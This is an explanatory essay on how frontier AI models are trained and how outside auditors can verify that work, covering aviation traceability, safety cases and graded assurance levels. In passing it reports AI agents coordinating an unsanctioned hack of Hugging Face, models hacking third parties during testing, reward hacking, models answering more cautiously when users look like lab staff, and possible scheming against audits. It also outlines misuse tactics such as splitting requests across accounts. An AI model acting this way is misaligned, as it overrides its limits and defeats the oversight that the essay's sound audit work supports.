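# Auditing how a frontier AI model was designed, trained and verified, and the limits of such audits

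## How a frontier model is developed and what an audit of that work is

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from universities, non-profits and evaluation groups, counts a system as frontier as long as its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The few companies that train such models, known as frontier developers, keep much of the process private. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that the public cannot see.

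A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, and its behaviour comes from many decisions that people, and now AI agents, made over months. Auditors of its development work backwards from the finished model and have to determine what evidence would let an outsider confirm how it came to be as it is.

Until recently this was mostly a research question. Then, on December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. "Monitor model safety" could also describe several different jobs,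 which are easier to tell apart if you know how a developer makes a model.

### From raw data to a model in use

Engineers start by gathering data, including text, code and images, from the public web, licensed archives and, increasingly, the output of earlier models. They then remove duplicates and spam, and some developers also remove material they don't want the model to learn, such as detailed work on dangerous pathogens. Engineers also set the mixture, which is the proportion of each kind of data the model will see, such as code relative to ordinary prose.

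Pretraining is the first large training run. The model begins as a huge set of random numbers, called weights. Training software feeds it a stretch of text, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. Mathematically, it lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

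During training, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. If a run goes wrong, engineers return to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there, perhaps with different settings or data. A finished model can therefore have abandoned branches in its history, and the final weights contain no list of them.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts a task, a reward signal scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a program that runs tests on the model's code, or from a second model that the developer has either trained to predict which of two answers people prefer or told to grade against written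 rules. The source of the score matters to an auditor because training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including tricks that satisfy the grader without doing the task.

Safety training uses the same tools with different examples and rewards. Developers write down how they want the model to behave, then train it, for example, to refuse requests for help with weapons or to report honestly on its own work. The two kinds of training often overlap. A single run may reward both coding skill and honesty, which can make it hard to tell afterwards which part of the run produced which behavior.

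Some safeguards, such as system prompts and classifiers, are outside the model's weights. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's text. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. Engineers can change either without retraining the main model, so the product may behave differently in April than it did in March even though the weights are identical.

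Testing runs throughout development and increases before release. Company staff do most of it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes a two-stage process. An internal team first checks whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help in developing a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment.

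Finally, someone decides whether the model goes to the public, to selected customers, or only to the company's own staff. A model used only inside the company can still cause harm, so Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use.

### Design layers, verification steps and the records they leave

Each of these stages involves a choice and, ideally, a check on that choice. The successive choices that shape a model's behaviour, such as what data went in, what the reward signal reinforced and what the classifier blocks, are its design layers. The checks on them are verification steps. For example, a decision to filter out pathogen research is part of a design layer, and sampling the filtered data to see whether any pathogen research remains is a verification step.

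Both leave records, though companies differ in what they write down and how long they keep it. The table lists the records a well-organized developer would normally have.

| Design layer | Records | A typical verification step |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Dataset versions, lists of sources, filter code and settings | Sampling the filtered data for material that should have gone |
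| Pretraining | Code version, run settings, training logs, checkpoints | Testing checkpoints during the run |
| Post-training with reward signals | Tasks, reward code, grader instructions, transcripts of attempts, checkpoints | Reading high-scoring transcripts for cheating |
| Safety training | Written rules of behaviour, training examples, preference labels | Testing refusals and honesty on unfamiliar cases |
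| Classifiers and system prompts | Prompt versions, classifier thresholds, deployment settings, alert logs | Deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards |
| Internal testing | Exact prompts, scoring rules, raw outputs, results | A second team repeating the test |
| Release or internal use | Risk assessments, sign-offs, minutes of meetings | Review by a board or an outsider |

A developer can design a safeguard without having a working check on it. Anthropic publishes risk reports, its own assessments of the severe risks from its models. According to a blogger's commentary on one of them, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. It then raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". An auditor who had read only the design documents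 during those months would probably have judged the safeguard sound. Finding the gap would have required the deployment settings and logs, or a live test.

Documents and logs may not be enough either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. Brundage and colleagues ask for both, and their list of what auditors should have access to includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

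### What counts as an audit

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI agents. Its staff had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude while the team was still part of the Alignment Research Center, and some people came to describe it as an auditor. METR corrected them, writing that it had not audited either model and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. It described the work as informal pilots and research collaborations.

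It gave three reasons. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to deploy. And the team's access was too limited for a proper evaluation, let alone an audit, because the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version, which had a longer context length and was better at solving problems. The testers had not examined the product on sale and were not free to report a bad result, though a customer who heard that GPT-4 had been through an audit might reasonably have assumed both.

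METR had done something closer to an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. (Brundage and colleagues also use the word for measurements of organisations.) In a recent example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Such work can be rigorous without showing how a model was developed, because many different training runs could produce the same high score on a research task.

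Reviewing a risk report means checking the developer's written argument, and the value of that check depends heavily on what the reviewers could see. METR staff reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report under very different terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the section on automated research, Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed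 the company's early warning threshold. Reviewers who saw only the company's own account would have had less evidence for such a disagreement.

An incident investigation starts from something that went wrong. In 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, through an unsanctioned message board. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises trying to understand what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) resulted from that visit. Having a specific event to explain narrows the search, but investigators learn little about parts of the pipeline that the event did not involve.

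In certification, a certifier tests a product against a published standard and either passes or fails it, and the maker may advertise a pass. The clearest examples come from outside AI. Underwriters Laboratories tests consumer products for companies that choose to pay for it, and aviation regulators approve aircraft designs in advance. Brundage and colleagues connect the Boeing 737 MAX disasters with excessive self-certification. Certifying a frontier model would require an agreed standard, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that technical standards were lacking even for capability tests.

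Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Verification here means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a stated figure for training compute. They concluded that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist as of December 2025. But they also define four assurance levels, which are stated degrees of confidence in an audit's conclusion, and they count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level. METR judged whether the company's evidence was reasonably complete, whether its reasoning held up, and whether the redactions in the public version were justified. METR called this work a review, so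 whether it counts as an audit depends on who is classifying it. That ambiguity is a problem because six companies have just promised to hire an auditor.

The closest thing to a full audit since then is probably METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had high access and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Another limit is that the assessment examined the speed of Anthropic's research rather than how any one model acquired its behaviour, which is harder to establish from outside.

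Some people in the field think it is too early to talk about auditing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra was one of the METR investigators in the Hugging Face case, though the essay gives her personal views. She would rather see outside groups produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, since they also hold that auditing needs meaningful standards to audit against. But the objection applies most strongly to claims that a model is safe. An auditor could in principle settle plainer questions of fact, such as whether a dataset went through a particular filter or whether the checkpoint that staff tested is the one the company released, even while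 people still disagree about the risk.

### Who does the work in late 2026

Company staff still do most of the checking, because they have the access and know the systems. Among outsiders, non-profits have been the most visible. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free model access from them. By its own account, it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and named SecureBio and Accenture as the company's other evaluators.

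Brundage and colleagues report that government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also examined models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. They doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing, and propose that private auditors do it under public supervision, much as in finance.

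Large commercial firms are only now starting to do this work. Accenture, a consulting company, will supply embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. Financial auditors and the security firms that carry out penetration tests (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses) already handle confidential company information under strict terms, so there are working practices to draw on. The necessary expertise may be scarcer. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team must match the development team role for role, and that it cannot audit any role it lacks. By that test, a team without someone who has built reward signals could not audit the reinforcement learning.

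The hardest questions about a model's history also tend to concern reinforcement learning. In July 2026 METR listed questions that a thorough outside investigation of agent misbehaviour should answer. One, The Decoder reported, was whether investigators can trace the behaviour to the specific training runs that reinforced it. METR acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months. Investigators would need the tasks, reward code, transcripts and checkpoints from those training runs, and some reason to believe that the records were complete and unaltered.

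## Linking each safety requirement to training steps and tests

An auditor who asks for every record will get the million documents that Chiodo warned about. It helps to start with a map that lists each thing the developer says the model must or must not do, the steps that should bring it about, and the tests that should confirm it. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have kept such maps for decades, and the rules for aircraft software are among the strictest.

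### How aviation engineers trace a requirement

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. The first version dates from 1982, and regulators recognised the current one in 2013, according to *Explicate '78* by NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018). Every piece of software has a level based on the worst effect its failure could have, from A (catastrophic for the aircraft) to E (no effect on safety).

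Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement forward to the evidence that the product meets it, and a result back to whatever produced it. Suppose the crew of an aircraft must hear a warning if it drops below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers break this requirement down into more detailed ones, such as how often the software reads the altitude. Programmers write code for each one, testers write tests, and the team records which code and tests belong to which requirement. An assessor can then trace the warning requirement to a passed test, or trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that developers must be able to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code.

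Tracing backwards catches code that no requirement calls for. Suppose the code contains a branch that silences the gear warning whenever a maintenance switch is on, and no requirement mentions the switch. The engineers run all the tests they wrote from the requirements, while a tool records which parts of the code run. The branch never runs, so the tool lists it as uncovered. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software handbook, gives four possible explanations for uncovered code: a requirement is missing, a test is missing, the code is a useless leftover, or it is there for some other configuration. The project manager has to act on any of them, even if the software has passed every test.

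The evidence a developer must provide depends on the level. Holloway and Graydon explain that at level D, the developer must show that the main software requirements follow from those of the wider system, and that the finished program satisfies them. Level C adds more detailed requirements and a check that the tests execute every statement in the code. At level B, the tests must also exercise each decision in the code both ways, and someone independent must do some of the checking.

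All of this only shows that the software meets its requirements. Holloway and Graydon point out that correctness amounts to safety here because what the aircraft needs from its software has already been determined in a separate process, outside DO-178C. If that process produced a bad requirement, a team could follow the standard perfectly and still build dangerous software.

### Where the chain breaks for a trained model

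The programmer who writes the gear warning knows which lines of code produce it, but nobody writes a model's weights to satisfy a requirement, and people generally cannot interpret them. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider it practically impossible to match weights to specific functions, and conclude that a trained model cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C. A 2021 survey, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, came to the same view.

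Coverage measurements also fail, and in a more misleading way. The code that runs a neural network is mostly a fixed series of multiplications and additions, so almost any input executes all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly chosen input reached 100% coverage. A team could therefore report full coverage after a single test and know almost nothing about what the model does. Coverage tools also can't flag behavior that the model learned by accident during training, because that behavior leaves no line of code unexecuted.

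*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier report on neural networks in aviation: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." If a developer claims that refusal training stops its model from helping with weapons, it needs experiments to show that the training is the cause. Ideally, the developer would train the model twice, with and without the refusal examples, and compare the two. Repeating a whole frontier training run would be extremely expensive, but a developer can repeat only part of post-training, starting from the same checkpoint each time. The comparison still covers only the requests that someone thought to test.

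If testers draw n requests at random from those the model will receive in use and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 clean results, that limit is about one in a thousand. The bound does not apply to someone trying to build a weapon, because they search for wording that works instead of sending random requests.

Dmitriev and colleagues found one way to fit a neural network into DO-178C. They treat the trained network as a set of detailed requirements, and the code that runs it as the implementation. The developer cannot trace those requirements to anything above them, but the standard has no objectives for detailed requirements at level D, so the gap has no effect. They also assume that the weights stay fixed in operation. The approach seems reasonable for software that can do little harm, but a model that helped someone release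 a dangerous pathogen would presumably belong at level A.

### What the European regulator checks instead

In a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out a substitute called learning assurance. If nobody can trace the step from requirements to weights, developers can at least check what goes into training and how it runs, then test the result on data the model has not seen. The goal is enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained component will meet its requirements on new inputs as well as familiar ones.

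For a system that finds the runway in camera images, the developer first defines the conditions in which it will operate, such as ranges of altitude, time of day, brightness and blur. The developer then sets requirements for the data, including where each image came from, how accurate its labels are, and whether the images as a whole represent those conditions. The images are split into three separate sets. During training, the developer uses one set to adjust the weights and another to compare versions, and keeps the third for verification. The developer verifies the model once after training and again in the form that will run on the aircraft.

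As one check, EASA suggests dividing each operating condition into intervals, which together form a grid of boxes, and counting the images in each box. Empty boxes point to missing data. With ten intervals per condition, three conditions produce 1,000 boxes and ten conditions produce ten billion. EASA also acknowledges that nobody could list every background that might appear in an image.

The grid is of little use for a frontier model, because users can type anything. Other parts of the method are more useful. For example, an auditor could reasonably ask a frontier developer where its data came from and whether it kept test data out of training.

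EASA's rule on derived requirements may be even more useful. Derived requirements arise during development and may not trace to any higher requirement, and developers must report them to the people assessing safety. For example, if a frontier model refuses to help with ordinary biology homework, an engineer might add a reward for answering. That reward would not come from any safety policy, and it would work against the refusal training. An auditor should look for additions like this and check whether the safety team knew about them.

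In the 2024 paper, EASA planned at first to accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only for software below the two most critical levels. It would accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D, and it left reinforcement learning for a later issue.

The rules are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA published its first detailed specifications for comment. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace) reported that they cover AI that assists people or works with them. A second proposal was due in 2026 to bring the framework into the rules for each area of aviation, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025). In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, and took comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026).

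*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, September 2026) still listed reinforcement learning and large language models among the "emerging technologies" for discussion at an event that month. Frontier developers rely heavily on both, so aviation can offer their auditors some good habits but no finished method.

### One requirement traced through a frontier model

Nobody can trace a requirement that a model not give serious help with biological weapons until someone defines "serious help". xAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), partly defines it. With advice from outside groups including SecureBio and RAND, the company identified five critical steps in biological and chemical weapons scenarios, and it restricts its models from giving detailed information or substantial assistance with them. An auditor can check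 each step, but even perfect tracing would not show whether xAI chose the right five or missed one. Judging that is a separate task, much like the separate safety process in aviation.

The table follows the requirement through six links that a developer might rely on. It assumes the auditor can see the company's records and test its systems.

| Link | Record that would prove it | Can an auditor check it today? | What failure would look like |
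|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering removes detailed work on dangerous pathogens | Filter code and settings, samples of removed and retained text, the dataset version used in training | Partly. Sampling can find material that slipped through, but it is much harder to prove that the model trained on this dataset and no other | A late batch of data skips the filter, or the filter misses papers in some languages |
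| Refusal training teaches the model to decline | Training examples, grader instructions, checkpoints from before and after | Partly. Comparing checkpoints can show that refusals rose, but only on the requests tested | The model refuses a direct question but answers it in harmless-looking pieces |
| A classifier blocks dangerous inputs and outputs | Classifier version and threshold, deployment settings, alert logs | Largely, for a particular product and date, through logs and live tests | The classifier is off for one product, or misses disguised requests |
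| An evaluation measures how much help the model can give | Prompts, scoring rules, raw outputs, the exact checkpoint tested | Largely. An auditor can repeat the test if the developer kept these | Staff test a weaker version, or leave out tools that real users have |
| A release gate stops a model that fails | A threshold set before testing, the results that decision-makers saw, a dated sign-off | Partly. Papers and interviews can establish the sequence of events, but the real reasons are harder to confirm | Managers loosen the threshold after seeing the score, or approve release before the results arrive |
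| Monitoring catches misuse after release | Alerts, staff responses, account actions, records of fixes | Partly. An auditor can send planted requests and see who responds, but undetected misuse leaves no alert to count | Someone spreads a project over many accounts and no alert connects them |

The classifier is probably the easiest safeguard to check because it is separate from the main model. It is also a trained model, so nobody can trace its weights either, but engineers can send the same requests with it on and off and compare the results. They can't switch refusal training off in this way. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap is a useful warning because the company missed a failure in one of the easier safeguards to check.

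Developers often report refusals as a percentage. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons requests for its Muse Spark model. An auditor would need the prompts to know whether the other 2% were harmless borderline questions or the most dangerous ones in the set. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, a person who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64).

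Developers usually reply, fairly, that they have several layers of protection. If refusal training misses 2% of dangerous requests and the classifier misses 5%, only one dangerous request in a thousand gets past both, provided their failures are unrelated. But a request presented as veterinary research might well get past both, so the auditor needs a test of all the safeguards working together. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the more general mistake of checking one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole system.

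Results for one kind of misuse may not apply to another either. The outside tests in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) showed that safeguards vary greatly by company and type of risk, and that attackers can get past some of them quickly and cheaply.

Evaluations can miss part of the requirement, too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes tests of models' biological and chemical knowledge, but none of whether a model could automate biological research or work with specialised biological tools. A model might do badly on the knowledge questions and still be dangerous in one of those ways. Gaps like these are fairly easy to spot if the auditor records which of the five critical steps each test covers.

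### Safety cases as an alternative

The map lists links for an auditor but doesn't explain why they should be enough. Some researchers would rather start from that question by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that safety cases now feature in the policies of leading frontier developers, and proposes borrowing more from older safety-critical industries. Its worked example combines dangerous weapons knowledge with deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in tests while having other aims.

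Holloway and Graydon break such an argument into parts. The conclusion is what the developer wants to show. The premises support it and ultimately rest on evidence such as test results. A warrant explains why the premises are enough to establish the conclusion. The case also gives the context, which defines the terms, and the assumptions, which the developer relies on without arguing for them.

For the bioweapons requirement, a developer might argue roughly as follows. Evaluations show that the model without safeguards could give serious help with two of the five critical steps. Outside experts spent several weeks attacking the full product and did not get reliable help with either. Monitoring records show that staff usually close a new loophole within a day. The developer reasons that an amateur would need sustained help with both steps, and that the safeguards would cut off that help. The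 developer also assumes that nobody steals the weights, since a thief could run the model without the classifier.

Laying out the argument this way makes it easy for critics to find its weak points. A critic might accept all the test results but doubt that several weeks of attacks reveal much about what a determined group could do in a year. Developers can also use statistical evidence to claim only as much as it supports, so they don't have to pretend that the model's weights trace to a requirement. According to a report from SRI, a research institute, developers can in principle tailor safety cases to a particular system more closely than general guidelines, and adapt them to new techniques faster.

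The main argument for tracing is that it makes it harder for a developer, who writes its own safety case, to present only the evidence that supports it. An auditor who asks for the record behind every link can see which records are missing. In ordinary software, tracing backwards from the code also reveals features that a safety case could easily overlook because nobody thought to argue about them.

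But even in aviation, tracing depends on a further argument that the objectives are sufficient. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the safety case implicit in DO-178C and often found no stated reason why a given set of objectives should be enough. The standard's committee broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why. Aviation can accept this partly because it has decades of experience with the standard. Frontier AI has no such record, so a completed table would be weaker evidence there than it is for aircraft software. In 2018 Holloway and Graydon also described work at the US Federal Aviation Administration on an alternative, optional route to approval, based on a small set of overarching properties.

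For frontier models, the safety case therefore seems the better way to justify a conclusion, provided that the auditor also keeps a map and compares the two. For instance, the imagined case above never mentions data filtering. The omission could be fine if the company does not rely on the filter, but it could also mean that someone checked the filtered data and found problems. The auditor should ask for the filter records before accepting the argument.

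## Choosing the scope of an audit and how much confidence it should give

Comparing a safety case with the records behind it could take weeks or years, depending on how many systems the auditor examines and how much of what the company says the auditor accepts without checking. The auditor and the company have to agree on both before the work starts. Readers also need to know what they agreed, because a three-week test of one model and a year-long audit inside the company can both conclude "we found no serious problems".

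### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two grades of confidence, reasonable assurance and limited assurance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) defines both in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its standard for checking claims other than past accounts. Both depend on engagement risk, the risk that an auditor reaches the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated (roughly, wrong by enough to matter to someone relying on it). For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to "an acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts more risk, but the result should still meaningfully increase readers' confidence.

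The wording of the conclusion differs too. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, such as that a figure is correct. With limited assurance, the auditor says only that they found nothing to suggest the figure was wrong, which is much easier to support after a brief review. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, says no auditor can give absolute assurance because the risk of a wrong conclusion never falls to zero.

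Suppose one in five claims of a certain kind is materially wrong. An auditor who catches half of the wrong ones will approve a false claim in 10% of engagements, and an auditor who catches 90% of them will do so in 2%. Financial auditors have well over a century of experience to help judge such risks, but nobody has comparable figures for claims about AI models.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

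Brundage and colleagues extend this scale upwards with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They treat AAL-2 as equivalent to reasonable assurance. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the dates are their January 2026 estimates of when each level could become feasible. Access is cumulative from left to right.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
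| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Outputs from several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff interviews | White-box access to all models; full training data; any process or decision | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice |
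| Methods | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attacks on safeguards | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive attacks; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Automated monitoring of models and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the monitoring itself |
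| Example conclusion | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release gate for this model | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
| Can detect | Dangers that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; practice that departs from policy | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
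| Cannot detect | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties | Completely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Cost | $300,000–$600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
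| Feasible | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

A developer might claim to test whether each large model it trains could help with biological weapons. At AAL-1, the auditor tests one model and takes the developer's word for the others. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the developer's tests, reads the release records and interviews staff, which could reveal that someone carelessly skipped a test. At AAL-3, the auditor follows every major training run and uses compute accounting to look for a large model missing from the list. At AAL-4, the auditor considers that the developer may have tampered with the records and the monitoring, and wants evidence from the chips themselves.

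AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control. Brundage and colleagues think governments might eventually need it to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

### Four ways a sound finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about everything they examined but readers still get the wrong idea of the company.

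An auditor might examine only a developer's best-behaved system. Developers also have research models, partner previews and internal tools, some with wider permissions than the public product. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts disclosures in summer 2026 showing that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. An auditor who had checked only how customers could use the products might have found them well controlled, but would have learned nothing about the risk those tests posed.

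Settings can change during or after an audit. Providers have switched to weaker or compressed models during outside evaluations, without telling anyone, when their servers were overloaded. A company could also give a chatbot a new tool the week after an audit, and the audit would then no longer describe the product.

Auditors who examine each part of a system separately can miss dangers that arise when the parts are combined. For example, a user can break a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and send them from several accounts, and each conversation might pass an auditor's test. Academic researchers demonstrated this tactic, and it later turned up in real misuse. Examining parts separately can also lead auditors to overestimate risk, since strong controls may keep the risk low even for a model with worrying tendencies.

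Finally, a developer's public product can be secure even if its training infrastructure isn't. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen. An auditor could find that the product's logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring work well while the servers that store the weights are poorly protected. Anyone who stole the weights could then run the model without those controls.

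Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. They think narrower audits can still be useful, as long as the report lists the assumptions needed to extend its findings to the whole company.

### What the auditor has to choose

Auditing one model is cheaper than auditing a whole company, and evaluators already know how to do much of the work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's assessments from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, with one or two models or model families in each entry. A company audit takes a much wider range of skills, and few people are available to provide them. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI.

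A reasonable compromise is to examine a few risks across the whole company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends starting with how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. This would cover internal use but leave out much of the risk from outside misuse.

The auditor also has to decide whether the audit should cover a single date or continue over time. A single-date audit is easier to plan and defend, but its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the model version, safety settings and form of deployment on which each conclusion depends. If these change materially, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level. They would have auditors examine governance and safety culture once or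 twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor settings and model behaviour continuously.

Guidelines from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, call for independent audits at least once a year. That seems too slow for frontier models. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol less than eleven months later, so a one-year certificate for GPT-5 would still have been valid when the newer model was ready for testing. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least quarterly. Continuous assessment costs more, and the company has to keep supplying data and staff time.

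Deliberate deception is harder to find than mistakes. Suppose 5% of a company's training logs contain an error. An auditor who picks 60 logs at random from a large collection has about a 95% chance of finding at least one with an error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). But if the company removes the incriminating logs before handing over the collection, the auditor could read all of it and still not find them. The auditor needs some independent way of knowing which logs should be there.

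An audit that looks only for errors is cheaper than one that also looks for deception, and staff may speak more freely to an auditor who isn't treating them as suspects. It would also catch many important problems, since companies can cause serious harm through carelessness. But a company under commercial pressure has reasons to hide bad news, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits have a weak record of detecting fraud. They argue that auditors should either state that some kinds of deception are out of scope or get unusually deep access. Stating this limit matters because many people assume that any audit rules out fraud.

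The model might also mislead the auditor. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, varied only the user's identity across the same tasks and found that frontier models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI lab employees, though the effects were small on average. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought there were "at least a few months" before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine audits. Those months have passed, so an auditor starting now should probably plan for such scheming.

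### Where the assessments of 2026 fall

Some well-known assessments fall below the scale. For the 2026 AI Safety Index, seven experts graded developers on public documents and survey answers, and no major lab scored above C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The grades are useful for comparing what companies disclose, but the experts did not check those disclosures against internal records.

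Most of METR's published reviews seem to belong at AAL-1. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials from Anthropic. The reviewers saw non-public evidence, but it concerned one model and came from the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic relied on a survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk. An audit at the lowest level can therefore still produce serious criticism, because finding a flaw in an argument takes less access than confirming that it is sound.

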